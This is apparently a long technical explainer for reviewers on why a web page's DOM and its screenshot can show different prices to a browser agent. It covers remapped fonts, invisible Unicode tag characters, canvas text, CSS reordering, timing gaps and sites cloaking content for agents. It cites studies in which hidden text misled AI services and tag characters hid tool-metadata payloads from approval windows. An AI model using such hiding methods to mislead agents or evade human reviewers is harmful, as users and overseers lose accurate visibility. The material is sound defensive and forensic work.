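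In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) built test files for 25 ways in which a PDF's printed text can differ from its extracted text, including font maps, hidden text and reading order. They sent the files to seven commercial AI services in March 2026, and each service was affected by between 12 and 21 of the 25.

How a file reaches the model can matter as much as which model reads it. None of the 25 worked in Gemini 3's web chat with documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, apparently because the service had switched from page images to extracted text without telling the user. A reader therefore can't tell what the model received from a log that gives only the name of the model and the PDF.

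Unusual font data in a PDF is weak evidence of tampering. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged font-decoding problems in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, compared with 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. These were ordinary public papers, and the scanner detects risky structures rather than malicious intent.

Spreadsheets can cause the same disagreement without any special font. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, describes a cell that stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because its number format shows amounts in thousands. Companies use such formats routinely, but many extraction tools return the stored number. In Li's tests, a file of this kind misled all four chat assistants and three of four coding agents in at least nine of ten trials.

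### Other differences between stored and drawn text

Most differences between a page's codes and its appearance are harmless, and few of them could change a price:

| Cause | In the DOM | On the screen | How common | Could it turn £45 into £52? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Extra codes | Nothing | Routine in emoji and some scripts | No |
| Direction controls | Characters in one order | Another order | Routine in Arabic and Hebrew, rare in English | No, 45 would become 54 |
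| Look-alike letters | A Cyrillic "а" | What looks like a Latin "a" | Routine in multilingual text, odd within one word | No |
| Icon font | A private code | A basket or gear | Routine | No, the DOM wouldn't contain 45 |
| `text-transform` | "Renew" | "RENEW" | Routine | No |
| Text added by CSS | "£45" | "£45 + £7 bin hire" | Routine | Not by itself |
| Masked password | The typed password | Dots | Routine | No |

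Unicode has a set of "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet but are normally invisible, so they can hide whole sentences. In 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* published a file that appeared to contain only a pair of square brackets. A script that listed the character codes found twelve more characters between the brackets, spelling "Language Log". Models can read such text, but *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that the windows where people approve an agent's tools still don't show it. Tag characters have a legitimate use in a few flag emoji, including those of England and Scotland, but elsewhere on an English page they deserve a closer look.

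Direction controls exist for scripts that run from right to left, but they can also make text stored backwards read forwards. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, found that the product's setting for social media uses no font. It stores the word "Okay" in reverse, replaces some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, and scatters invisible characters through it. Direction controls then display the letters in the right order. A search for "Okay" in the DOM would fail, so a reviewer who searches for a price and finds nothing should also list the character codes one by one.

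Icon fonts use a part of Unicode reserved for private use. In its specification, Microsoft tells font designers to use these codes for symbols that Unicode lacks. A private code in the DOM is usually an icon, such as a shopping basket or a menu button, but if the screen shows digits where the DOM has private codes, that is a sign of deliberate remapping.

CSS can change text as the browser draws it. The `text-transform` property changes letter case, and the change appears in `innerText` but not in the raw DOM text.

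CSS can also add words before or after an element's own text. These words are missing from the DOM's text, and from a saved HTML file if the stylesheet is separate. If the council's stylesheet adds "+ £7 bin hire" after the price, a text-only agent may receive £45 for a service that costs £52. The screenshot would show both amounts rather than a single £52, so the reviewer could tell the two causes apart.

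Password fields show dots in the screenshot to protect privacy, but the browser holds the real password. A structured record that saves the contents of form fields may include the password, so developers should remove it before they store the log.

### What the record must contain

To settle whether a font displayed £45 as £52, a reviewer needs the screenshot and the font file that the browser used. HTML normally contains only a link to the font, and the site can later put a different file at that address. If the fonts take too much space to store, the log can keep a hash of each one, which is a short value computed from the file's contents. A hash can confirm that a font obtained later is the same one, but it can't be used to rebuild the font. A hash that differs from that of the font's public release proves little, because many sites remove unused characters from fonts to make them load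 faster.

The log should also record which font the browser applied to the price. CSS usually lists several fonts in order of preference, and the browser moves down the list if one fails to load. Some sites show text in a substitute font until the intended one loads, so a resident could briefly see £45 before it became £52. Chrome's developer tools can show which font was used to render an element.

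With the font file, the reviewer can draw the exact string from the DOM. If "£45" comes out as £52, the font explains the disagreement and both records are accurate. Reading the character map with a library such as fontTools, as documented in *cmap*, is a useful first step, but the map gives glyph numbers, not shapes, so the reviewer still has to draw the glyphs.

Tritium automates the drawing. Its software draws the letters of the alphabet and the ten digits with the font, reads the picture with OCR, and calculates:

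accuracy = 1 − (edits needed to correct the OCR result ÷ characters expected)

A font that draws every character correctly should score 1. The council's font would get two of the 80 characters in Tritium's test string wrong, for a score of 1 − 2/80 = 0.975. Even a score this high is a warning, because two wrong digits are enough to change the price. However, OCR can misread a decorative font that draws the right characters, and Tritium's version of the check covers only unaccented letters and digits. Testing characters separately would also miss fonts that replace a whole sequence of characters with a different shape, as many do when they join "f" and "i". Drawing the exact string avoids this last problem.

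Replaying the saved DOM without the font can mislead the reviewer. If the page stored its price as private codes, the replay will show empty boxes or stray symbols, so the reviewer can tell that something is missing. Tritium found that LibreOffice, a free office suite, filled in symbols from Wingdings. But if the page used the council's font, the DOM contains ordinary digits, and any substitute font will draw them as a normal £45. The reviewer could then conclude that the page had shown £45 and that the screenshot was wrong.

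## Screen content that the DOM lacks or orders differently

Hidden text and remapped fonts both leave characters in the DOM that a reviewer can examine. But if the council's site draws the price on a canvas, the £52 on the screen may not appear in the DOM.

### Text painted on a canvas

A canvas is a rectangle of pixels that a page's scripts can draw on. WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, suggests it for graphs, game graphics and other images made on the fly. A script can also write text on it with `fillText()`, which colours the pixels but adds no characters to the DOM, so the DOM holds only the canvas element.

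Developers can put ordinary HTML inside a canvas element as fallback content. A browser that supports canvas and runs scripts doesn't paint the fallback, but screen readers can still read it. Keyboard users can also move focus to invisible buttons in the fallback.

The council's page might contain this:

```
<canvas id="price" width="300" height="60">Annual price £45</canvas>
<script>
  const ctx = document.getElementById("price").getContext("2d");
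  ctx.font = "24px sans-serif";
  ctx.fillText("Annual price £52", 20, 40);
</script>
```

Somebody updated the script this year and forgot the fallback, so the two stored records differ even though both are accurate. A sighted resident or an image-only agent would get £52, while a blind resident or a text-only agent would get £45.

The browser does not keep the two prices the same. WICG's *HTML-in-Canvas*, a proposal from a group that drafts new web features, acknowledges that fallback content may not match the picture. According to ICS MEDIA's *HTML-in-Canvas API* (2026), developers rarely supply a readable fallback, mainly because keeping two versions synchronized is hard. TPGi's *HTML5 canvas sub DOM* (2020) found that almost all existing fallback text told people to get a better browser. An outdated £45 is therefore possible, but a canvas with no price in the DOM is more likely.

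In a DOM snapshot, fallback text normally has no layout entry, so it resembles text with `display: none`. The reviewer can tell them apart by looking for a canvas among the text's ancestors. The canvas has a box, so the reviewer can also check whether the £52 in the screenshot falls inside it, but the box doesn't show which part of the picture corresponds to which fallback element. A comment in WHATWG's *Clarify how canvas fallback content relates to the accessibility tree* describes a feature that would have linked them, but Chrome's developers built only a prototype and never shipped it.

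Logging software can save the canvas as a separate image with `toDataURL()`, but the browser blocks this if the page has drawn an image from another site without that site's permission. To recover the characters, the software can replace `fillText()` with a version that records each string and its position before drawing it. The software must make this replacement before the page's scripts run, and it will still miss text drawn by other means, such as WebGL.

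### Applications that draw their own text

Some widely used applications draw most of their text this way. Google (2021) announced that Google Docs would move from HTML to canvas over several months, to improve performance and make documents look more consistent across platforms. Google warned that the change might break some browser extensions that relied on the old HTML. Agents that read documents through the DOM also rely on that HTML.

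Docs can supply a parallel text for screen readers, but by default it draws its canvas without annotations, according to a comment in a script from Chromium (2024). The script turns the annotations on, which lets the browser build an accessibility tree for the document. Google's help page describes an equivalent setting for users in the Tools menu, which ChromeOS turns on automatically when its own screen reader is running.

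Even with the setting on, the tree may not hold the whole document at once. Santa Clara University's *Using Google Docs with a Screen Reader* notes that Docs may use live regions, elements whose changes a screen reader announces, to have text read aloud as the user moves through the document. A structured record taken at one moment might then contain only the line the user had reached. If the agent read the council's charges in a Google Doc, the log should include whether the setting was on.

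Flutter, a toolkit for building apps for phones, desktops and the web, draws its whole interface on a single canvas. According to Flutter's *Web accessibility*, the toolkit can translate its internal description of the interface into HTML for screen readers. For performance reasons, it does this only if the user presses an invisible button labelled "Enable accessibility" or the developer has turned the feature on in code.

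On a renewal page built with Flutter, the structured record might therefore contain that one button and no price. Pressing it would add the service, the price and the "Renew" button to the record, while the screen could look the same. A text-only agent might do this itself, so the reviewer should check whether it did so before or after the DOM capture. The button that adds this content is easy to find because Flutter names its element `flt-semantics-placeholder`. An outdated price is less likely here than in hand-written fallback content, because Flutter generates the HTML from the running application.

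Yutori's *The bitter lesson for web agents* describes a map on the San Francisco planning department's site that DOM-based agents can't see because it is a canvas. It also describes a shop page that displayed a metal cube as sold out. The list of sizes in the HTML had no such label, and the stock figure of zero was in a block of script data. ChatGPT got the cube's availability wrong. Yutori sells agents that work visually, so it has a reason to look for such cases, but its examples are specific enough to be useful.

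### Placing HTML inside a canvas

Chrome for Developers' *HTML-in-Canvas in Chrome 157* describes a new browser feature meant to close this gap. Developers can put HTML elements inside a canvas and draw them there with `drawElementImage()`. The text stays in the DOM and the accessibility tree, and users can select it and search for it. Chrome Platform Status' *Chrome 157 Release Notes* (2026) list the stable release as scheduled for 3 November 2026.

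Other browsers are further behind. ICS MEDIA reports that the proposal has reached Stage 3 of WHATWG's process and that implementation work has begun in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has not taken a position. Existing canvas applications also have to adopt the feature before their text becomes readable.

The picture and the DOM can still disagree. In a demonstration by ICS MEDIA, a script draws a clock once, and the drawn copy stops while the clock in the DOM keeps running. If the council's script drew £52 and the site then corrected the price to £45 without redrawing it, the screen would show the old price and the DOM the new one. This is the reverse of the outdated fallback, so the reviewer can't assume that the drawn price is current. Developers can avoid the problem by redrawing whenever the browser signals that the elements have changed.

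The feature also makes the layout test less reliable. According to WICG, elements prepared for drawing take part in layout and behave as if visible, even before a script draws them. The snapshot might therefore show a normal box for a £45 that nobody could see. The reviewer can recognise such a canvas by the attribute `content="drawable"`, or `layoutsubtree` in the earlier trial version.

### Text in images and video

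When a price is inside an image file, the DOM holds the file's address and any text alternative the developer wrote. Like canvas fallback, that text can be outdated. A CSS background image has no text alternative of its own. Unless the screenshot is legible, the log must include the image file, not just its address, as with fonts.

In *Machine-Readable Ads* (July 2025), Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl tested how agents responded to words that existed only as pixels. They built a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, with banners, videos and subscription offers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash operated the site through Browser Use, which the researchers describe as centred on the DOM. Each model attempted ten tasks ten times, making 300 runs in total. The researchers also tested OpenAI's Operator, which worked from screenshots.

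In follow-up tests, the researchers changed the advertising banners at the sides of the page and counted how often the agents clicked them:

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" drawn in the image | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real HTML button over the image | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Off-screen text describing the banner | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested |

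A full sentence in the image, inviting the reader to click and subscribe, also got no clicks. But the page had a "Subscribe" link at the top, and an agent could have read the banner and preferred the link. This possibility matters most for Operator, which used the link even when the banner had a real button. For the other three agents, the rise from no clicks to between five and seven is better evidence that they depended on the DOM. There were few runs, and newer models have replaced all four agents, so the finding is about agents of mid-2025.

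The off-screen text got the most clicks, although sighted visitors could not read it. Its format mattered, since in all 30 runs the same three models ignored a description placed in a made-up attribute for language models.

Video adds a timing problem. In one test, a 12-second advertisement showed a discount code for about two seconds. GPT-4o found the code once in ten runs, by chance, and the other two Browser Use models never did. Operator also failed every time, because no single frame showed both the shop's name and the code. A log with one screenshot per step could also include a frame with "£52" but miss the frame naming the service. When Nitu and colleagues put a text version of the video in the DOM, the Browser Use agents used the text and ignored the video.

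### Closed shadow trees and cross-origin frames

The tool that made the record can miss text that is in the browser's structure, such as text in a shadow tree. A shadow tree is a separate tree of elements attached to one element on the page, which developers use to build self-contained components. The browser draws the shadow tree in place of the element's ordinary contents, which appear only if the component includes a slot for them.

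Suppose the council's HTML contains `<price-tag>£45</price-tag>`, and the component's shadow tree contains £52 and no slot, so the screen shows £52. HTML saved the usual way, with `outerHTML`, leaves out the shadow tree and contains only £45.

A script on the page can enter an open shadow tree through the element's `shadowRoot` property, but the property returns `null` for a closed tree. A serializer that runs as an ordinary page script will therefore miss the £52 if the tree is closed. Chrome's debugging commands can read both kinds of tree, and the browser includes the contents of both in the accessibility tree.

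A frame embeds one web page inside another. If the embedded page comes from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, domain and port, the browser stops the outer page's scripts from reading it. The council might use such a frame for a payment company's form that shows the final price. HTML saved from the council's page would include the frame's address but not the form or its price.

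Chrome often runs cross-origin frames in separate processes, so a debugging tool may have to connect to each frame and capture it separately. The captures then happen at slightly different times. Playwright can read the frames one by one, but the developer still has to save the results together.

| Content | HTML saved by a page script | Chrome DOM snapshot | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
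| Text painted on canvas | No | No | Only if the site supplies a copy | Yes |
| Canvas fallback text | Yes | Yes, normally without a box | Yes | No |
| Text in an image file | Text alternative only | Text alternative only | Text alternative only | Yes |
| Text in a video | No | No | No | The current frame only |
| Closed shadow tree | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-origin frame | Address only | May need a separate capture | May need a separate capture | Yes |

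The screenshot column applies only to content that was in the viewport, and it has an exception for cross-origin frames inside a canvas. When Chrome draws HTML in a canvas, it leaves out cross-origin content because a script could otherwise read the pixels. A price in such a frame would be missing from both the screen and the outer page's DOM.

### The same words in a different arrangement

Both records can contain every word on the page and still give the garden-waste service different prices. The order of elements in the HTML usually determines their order on the screen, but CSS can change it in several ways:

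| CSS feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| `order` | Gives the items in a flexible row or grid a new sequence |
| `flex-direction: row-reverse` | Lays out a row from the opposite end |
| Grid placement | Puts an item in a chosen row and column |
| `position: absolute` | Takes an item out of the normal flow and puts it at chosen coordinates |
| `transform` | Moves, rotates, scales or mirrors an item after layout |

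Developers use all of these for ordinary purposes, such as moving a picture above its caption on a phone. None of them changes the DOM, and the accessibility tree normally keeps the DOM's order too. A newer CSS property, `reading-flow`, lets developers give screen readers the visual order instead.

A reversed row can mislead by itself. If the HTML contains "Garden waste, £45, Bulky waste, £52", the screen shows "£52, Bulky waste, £45, Garden waste" from left to right. A reader who expects each price to follow its service would take £45 as the price of bulky waste.

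Grid placement can swap the prices completely:

```
<div class="charges">
  <span class="a">Garden waste</span> <span class="b">£45</span>
  <span class="c">Bulky waste</span>  <span class="d">£52</span>
</div>

.charges { display: grid; grid-template-columns: 180px 60px; }
.a { grid-area: 1 / 1; }   .b { grid-area: 2 / 2; }
.c { grid-area: 2 / 1; }   .d { grid-area: 1 / 2; }
```

The two numbers in each `grid-area` rule are the row and the column. The stylesheet puts £52 in the first row, beside "Garden waste", and £45 in the second, beside "Bulky waste". A designer could cause this accidentally by writing the rules for an earlier version of the list.

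The DOM and the screenshot now contain the same six words ("garden", "bulky", "waste" twice, and the two prices), but they differ in which price goes with which kind of waste. A program that compares lists of words would find no difference, and a search for either price would succeed in both records.

Kulikowski and More explain that an agent reading HTML assumes a "Buy Now" button belongs to the product whose container it is in, whereas an agent reading a screenshot can match the button to the product closest to it on the screen. In the garden-waste case, a text-only agent would probably take £45 as the price, and an image-only agent would probably take £52.

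The order of elements may also affect which offer an agent picks. When Nitu and colleagues put identical banners with buttons on both sides of the newspaper page, every banner click went to the left one. They suggest that the agents read from top to bottom and left to right, and stopped at the first acceptable offer. The test didn't separate DOM order from screen order, so it can't show which the agents followed.

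### Checking positions with saved boxes

A snapshot with box coordinates lets the reviewer reconstruct the pairing on the screen. For the council's grid, it might contain these values, in pixels:

| Text | Left | Top | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden waste | 40 | 300 | 110 | 24 |
| £45 | 220 | 340 | 36 | 24 |
| Bulky waste | 40 | 340 | 100 | 24 |
| £52 | 220 | 300 | 36 | 24 |

Two pieces of text are in the same row if their boxes overlap vertically. The bottom of a box is its top plus its height, so:

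overlap = smaller bottom − larger top

"Garden waste" and £52 overlap vertically by 324 − 300 = 24 pixels, the full height of the text. For £45, the same calculation gives 324 − 340 = −16, so it doesn't overlap with "Garden waste". Garden waste therefore appeared on the same line as £52 on the screen, although £45 comes straight after it in the DOM.

The reviewer can compare the two boxes without the scroll offset, because both use the same coordinate system. To find the boxes in the screenshot, the reviewer has to subtract the scroll offset and adjust for any difference in scale. The reviewer can test this conversion on a heading or button that is easy to recognise in both records.

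Vertical overlap works for rows but not for every design. On a page of cards, the price may be below the service's name, so the reviewer should also compare the left and right edges. A border or coloured background in the screenshot can help show which price belongs to which card.

Transforms need an extra check. The browser function `getBoundingClientRect()` returns the upright rectangle that encloses an element after any transforms. For an element of width *w* and height *h*, rotated by an angle θ, that rectangle measures:

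width = w × |cos θ| + h × |sin θ|

height = w × |sin θ| + h × |cos θ|

Turning the 36 × 24 price by 90 degrees gives a box of 24 × 36, which is easy to notice. Turning it by 180 degrees or mirroring it leaves the size unchanged. An element containing "66" would look like "99" after a 180-degree turn, though its DOM text and box size would stay the same.

The computed `transform` style reveals these cases. For a flat element, the browser reports it as `matrix(a, b, c, d, e, f)`, in which the last two numbers move the element and the first four rotate, scale, skew or mirror it. The reviewer can calculate:

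determinant = a × d − b × c

A negative determinant means the transform mirrors the text. A determinant close to zero means it shrinks the text's area to almost nothing. For example, scaling a price to 1% in both directions gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A half-turn has a determinant of 1, the same as untransformed text, but its *a* and *d* are both −1 instead of 1.

Rotation and mirroring won't turn 45 into 52 in an ordinary font, but moving each price by one row swaps them as the grid does. A transform on a container affects everything inside it, so the log should include the styles of the price and all its ancestors. It should also include `translate`, `rotate` and `scale`, which CSS can set as separate properties that don't appear in the `transform` value.

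## How a screenshot can misstate what was on the screen

The checks on fonts, canvases and layout all use the screenshot as evidence of what the screen showed. But a screenshot captures one moment, and the software that takes it can alter the picture, leave out part of the screen, or send the model a smaller copy than the one in the log.

### Two captures at two moments

Suppose the council's page loads with last year's price, and a script fetches the current one after the software has copied the DOM but before it takes the screenshot:

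| Time | Event | Price on the live page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The software copies the DOM | £45 |
| 180 ms | A script updates the price | £52 |
| 300 ms | The software takes the screenshot | £52 |
| 4,000 ms | The agent clicks "Renew" | £52 |

The stored DOM has a price of £45 and the stored screenshot has £52, and each was correct when it was captured. The DOM copy is a stale snapshot, a structured record captured before the page changed to what the screenshot shows. A text-only agent would have received the £45 price and agreed to the purchase, even though the price was now £52.

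If a log has both capture times but not the time of the update, a reviewer can conclude only that a late price change, if there was one, happened within those 300 milliseconds. Network traffic can help narrow down the time. Playwright emits an event for each response the page receives, and a developer can log each event with a timestamp. Anthropic's browser tool can list a tab's requests with their timing, but that function is off by default. A response containing "52" that arrived at 170 ms would be strong evidence of a late update.

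The reviewer can infer much less if the log kept only one time:

- **DOM copy at 0 ms.** The DOM contained £45 at that moment. The screenshot could be older, in which case the price fell from £52 to £45.
- **Screenshot at 300 ms.** The screen showed £52 at that moment. If the DOM copy is newer, the price had dropped to £45 and the agent may have stayed within its limit.
- **Click at 4,000 ms.** The reviewer knows neither the order of the two captures nor how old each one was.

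The agent's source code can sometimes show which record was made first. If the software always copies the DOM before taking the screenshot, the £45 was recorded first, but the time between the two records is still unknown.

Timestamps can also be missing or wrong. Playwright's screenshot tool for AI models puts the time, to the millisecond, in its default file names, but a request can supply its own name, such as `homepage.png` in one of Playwright's examples, which doesn't include the time. Playwright can replace the page's clock with a simulated one, so a time printed on the page may be false. Claude can't check an image's age from the file's metadata because it doesn't receive any, according to Anthropic's *Vision*.

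Developers can avoid most of this uncertainty by copying the DOM again right after the screenshot. If the first copy has £45 and the second has £52, the price changed between them. If both have £45, a late change probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because the price would have had to rise and fall back within a fraction of a second.

### Between the screenshot and the click

The page has more time to change after the screenshot than between the two captures. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the gap from screenshot to action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. The garden-waste agent took 3.7 seconds. If the price was equally likely to change at any moment, it was about twelve times as likely to change in those 3.7 seconds as in the 0.3 seconds between the captures. If it changed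 after both captures, the two records could agree on a price that was out of date by the time the agent clicked. Xu also found that a page can change between the screenshot and the click while the frames stay identical.

Playwright's checks before a click don't protect against a misleading screenshot. They run on the live page and test whether the button is visible, still, enabled and uncovered, but they don't check the text around it. In an example from Playwright, a site replaces a disabled "Sign Up" button with an enabled one while Playwright is waiting, and Playwright clicks the new button.

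Agents that click by element reference have a similar gap. A reference stops being valid when the tab navigates or its DOM changes materially, and the developer's code has to detect this and return an error. If the council's script changed only the digits of the price, the "Renew" button would still be the same element, so the click would go through without an error.

One screenshot can also cover several actions. Claude can return a batch, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot, and the developer's software runs the whole batch before Claude receives any results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* notes that Claude typically ends a batch with a screenshot, and that developers can attach one if it doesn't. That final screenshot shows the page after the actions. If the log stores it under the same step as the click, the £52 might come from a confirmation page that the agent had not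 yet reached when it decided to renew. The reviewer should therefore check whether the stored screenshot was taken before or after the click.

### Screenshot settings

By default, Playwright captures only the viewport. With the full-page setting, it captures everything a person could scroll to, which Playwright's *Screenshots* compares to having a very tall screen. A full-page image could show £52 near the bottom of the page even though the window showed only the top.

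A tool can take a full-page screenshot by briefly enlarging the viewport or by having the browser draw beyond it, which Browserless' *ScreenshotOptions* lists as a separate setting. Enlarging the viewport makes the browser lay the page out again. A banner designed to fill half the window's height would grow from 360 pixels in a 720-pixel window to 2,240 pixels in a 4,480-pixel one, and could cover a price that was visible at the original size. Playwright advises developers to set the viewport size before opening a page, because many websites don't expect a phone's screen to change size. A full-page screenshot can usually be identified by its height, which is greater than the viewport height multiplied by the device scale (the number of screen pixels per CSS pixel).

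A screenshot of a single element can mislead in the same way, because Playwright scrolls the element into view before capturing it, according to the web-scraping company ScrapeGraphAI. A close-up of the price therefore doesn't show that the price was already in the window.

Other settings change what the page looks like during the capture:

| Playwright setting | Default | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
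| `animations: "disabled"` | Off | Skips finite animations to their end and resets endless ones to their start |
| `style` | None | Applies an extra stylesheet during the capture |
| `mask` | None | Covers chosen elements with a solid box, pink unless the developer picks another colour |
| `caret: "hide"` | On | Removes the blinking text cursor |

Suppose the council's page fades from £45 to £52 over two seconds. With animations disabled, the screenshot shows £52 at once, while a resident at that moment would still see £45. If a banner alternates endlessly between two offers, the screenshot would always show the first. The setting only affects animations and transitions that the browser runs, so it doesn't stop a script that swaps the text on a timer.

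Taking a screenshot can change the page. When Playwright skips a transition to its end, the browser fires a `transitionend` event, and a script waiting for that event might then update a price on the page.

Developers use Playwright's extra screenshot stylesheet to hide clocks and other moving parts so that screenshots are repeatable. If it hides a price, the price will be missing from the image, and the saved DOM and styles won't show why. A mask is easier to notice because it appears as a pink box, but Playwright also masks invisible elements, so the box doesn't prove that anything was visible underneath.

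A font that loads late can change the image even when no setting does. A screenshot taken before the digit-swapping font loaded would show £45. Software can wait for `document.fonts.ready`, the browser's signal that the fonts have loaded. The screenshot will then be consistent, but it will miss the £45 that was on the screen earlier. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs the options that the software passed to the screenshot command.

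### Menus and prompts outside the page

Many browser tools capture only the page. Screenshots from Anthropic's browser tool, for example, don't include the window frame or desktop, so they leave out things a person at the screen would see, including the address bar and any permission prompt, such as a request to share the user's location.

Drop-down lists are a less obvious omission. On some systems, the operating system draws the open list of a `<select>` menu, so the page capture misses it. The instructions for *computer use preview*, Google's sample browser agent, list this as a known issue that prevents the agent from sending the correct screenshot to the model. Mozilla's *marionette.screenshot can't get hold of popups*, a long-running Firefox bug report, explains that the pop-up is a separate window and can extend past the edge of the browser window. Anthropic points out that a model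 in this position appears to be failing at the task when the actual problem is that it can't see the menu.

The council's form might have a menu with "Small bin, £45" and "Large bin, £52". The DOM contains both options, but a screenshot of the closed menu shows only the selected one. Saved HTML normally keeps the original `selected` attribute after somebody picks another option, so it could mark £45 as selected while the screen shows £52. Logging the menu's current value avoids this problem.

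Dialogs raised by a page's scripts appear in neither the screenshot nor the DOM. Suppose the council's site opens one when the agent clicks "Renew", with the message "The price is now £52. Continue?" Playwright automatically dismisses such dialogs, which amounts to pressing "Cancel", unless the developer has written code to handle them. That code may accept every dialog, as the one-line example in Playwright's documentation does. The agent would then renew at £52 although the model had never received the message. With Claude's Chrome extension, a dialog blocks the agent's commands, and Anthropic tells users to dismiss it by hand. The reviewer would need a log of each dialog's message and whether the software accepted it.

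A screenshot of the whole desktop would include an open menu or dialog, but also other windows, which may cover part of the page.

### The smaller copy that the model received

Scaling a screenshot down for the model shrinks its digits in proportion:

height received = height stored × (width received ÷ width stored)

For Claude, two limits determine the new size. Anthropic divides an image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels and counts them, rounding up in each direction:

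patches = ⌈width ÷ 28⌉ × ⌈height ÷ 28⌉

On the standard tier, the image can have at most 1,568 patches and neither side can exceed 1,568 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models are on a high-resolution tier, with limits of 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels. For a price whose digits are 16 pixels tall in the stored file, the limits have these effects:

| Stored screenshot | Standard tier | Digits | High-resolution tier | Digits |
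|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 1456 × 819 | 12.1 px | Not resized | 16 px |
| 3840 × 2160 | 1456 × 819 | 6.1 px | 2576 × 1449 | 10.7 px |
| 1280 × 4480, full page | 448 × 1568 | 5.6 px | 736 × 2576 | 9.2 px |

The full-page image has fewer pixels than the 3840 × 2160 one, but it loses the most detail because its long side has to shrink to fit.

The second row depends on device scale. A 3840 × 2160 image may come from a high-density display, such as a Mac's, that uses two pixels for each CSS pixel in both directions. Digits 16 CSS pixels tall then take up 32 pixels in the file and shrink to 12.1, the same as on an ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen. On a display with a device scale of 1, they shrink to 6.1. The image's dimensions don't show which case applies, but the reviewer can measure the digits in the image or look up the device scale in the log.

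Digits about six pixels tall are easy to confuse. In a common design for tiny digits, three pixels wide and five tall, a 2 and a 5 differ in only four of the fifteen pixels. A model would have to misread both digits to read £52 as £45, but only one to read it as £22 or £32, which would also have been within the resident's limit. Poor resolution could therefore explain why an image-only agent renewed, but it can't explain the £45 in the DOM.

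OpenAI's models resize images according to a "detail" setting. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image comes to 35,344 patches at "original" detail, which is over the limit, and 2,500 at "high". The image is square, so each side goes from 188 patches to 50, about 27% of its original length, and 16-pixel digits end up just over 4 pixels tall. If the log has only the original file, the reviewer also needs the model's name and the detail setting to work out what size of image the model received.

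Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can also make text hard to read, especially after several rounds, and recommends inspecting the images sent to the model. A developer might store a sharp PNG but send the model a JPEG.

The stored screenshot can also show less detail than the model received. Anthropic's browser tool lets Claude request an enlarged view of one region. If the developer's code captures that region again at a higher resolution, the small digits become readable, but enlarging the copy that has already been shrunk adds no detail.

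The model may also have received no image. Playwright's tool for AI models has an option that keeps images out of its responses, so a screenshot file in the log doesn't prove the model received it.

### Text too faint to see

A screenshot can contain text that nobody looking at the screen would notice. Suppose the council's page prints the old £45 in #FEFEFE on white. In a lossless PNG file, each colour channel has a value of 254 in the text and 255 in the background. Image software can stretch that difference over the whole range:

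new value = 255 × (old value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

In that part of the page, the formula turns pixel values of 254 into 0 and leaves 255 unchanged, so the price becomes black on white and OCR can read it easily. A reviewer can use the formula to look for faint text in a stored screenshot. Finding £45 this way would show that the page rendered it, but not that a resident saw it or the model read it.

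The copy sent to the model might not contain the faint text. JPEG discards small differences in colour, so it can erase a difference of one step out of 255. Resizing also makes thin strokes paler. When an image shrinks from 3840 to 1456 pixels wide, a one-pixel stroke covers 0.38 of a pixel. A black line is then averaged with the white around it and becomes a grey of about 255 × (1 − 0.38) = 158. Pale grey text that a person could read on the screen may therefore be nearly invisible in the smaller copy.

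### Different pages for automated browsers

A website can send an agent a different page from the one an ordinary visitor would get. The DOM and the screenshot can then agree with each other, but both differ from the visitor's page.

Websites can recognise an agent in several ways. Automated browsers normally set a flag, `navigator.webdriver`, that any script on the page can read. Sites also receive the network address of the machine running the browser, which for many agents is in a data centre, possibly in another country. The agent may also lack the cookies and logins in the resident's own browser. Any of these differences could change a price even if the site wasn't designed to treat AI differently. For example, the council might offer £45 to new customers and £52 to existing ones.

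Some sites openly offer agents a different version of a page. The HTML page for Grafana's *screenshot([options])*, part of a testing tool's manual, has a notice asking AI agents to request a Markdown version, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. An agent can get it from the same address by changing the `Accept` header in its request. Grafana does this to save space in the model's input. A council that did the same could update the price in one version and forget to update the other.

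There is less evidence of sites deceiving agents in this way. Khodayari and colleagues describe cloaking, which means showing different content to different kinds of visitor, as a recent idea for hiding content from agents, and one that few sites have adopted. However, they found that roughly 3,000 of the prompt injections in their collection were meant to identify AI bots. Site owners' interest in detecting agents is therefore well documented, but the study doesn't report how often sites alter prices.

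The agent's own software can also replace the page. Playwright can answer a page's requests with made-up data or responses saved in an earlier session, which developers use for testing. If the garden-waste agent ran on responses saved last year, the screenshot and the DOM would both show £45 while the council's live site charged £52.

The two records can also disagree because they came from separate requests that returned different pages. Anthropic's web fetch tool runs on Anthropic's servers, while its browser tool runs on the developer's machine. If a developer took the text from the fetch tool and the screenshot from the browser, the council's site would receive two requests from different network addresses, and it could return £45 to one and £52 to the other. The reviewer should check that the structured record is a copy of the page in the browser and not a second download.

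To test whether a site treats the agent differently, the reviewer can open the page several times in the agent's browser and in an ordinary one, with the same login and location and at about the same time. Suppose the agent's browser gets £45 on all five visits and the ordinary browser gets £52 on all five. If the site were picking one of the two prices at random on each visit, the probability of that exact pattern would be 1 in 1,024. But many sites that test prices store a visitor's group in a cookie, so the reviewer has to clear the cookies before each visit, or the ten visits may give only two independent results.

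## Which record AI models follow when the two conflict
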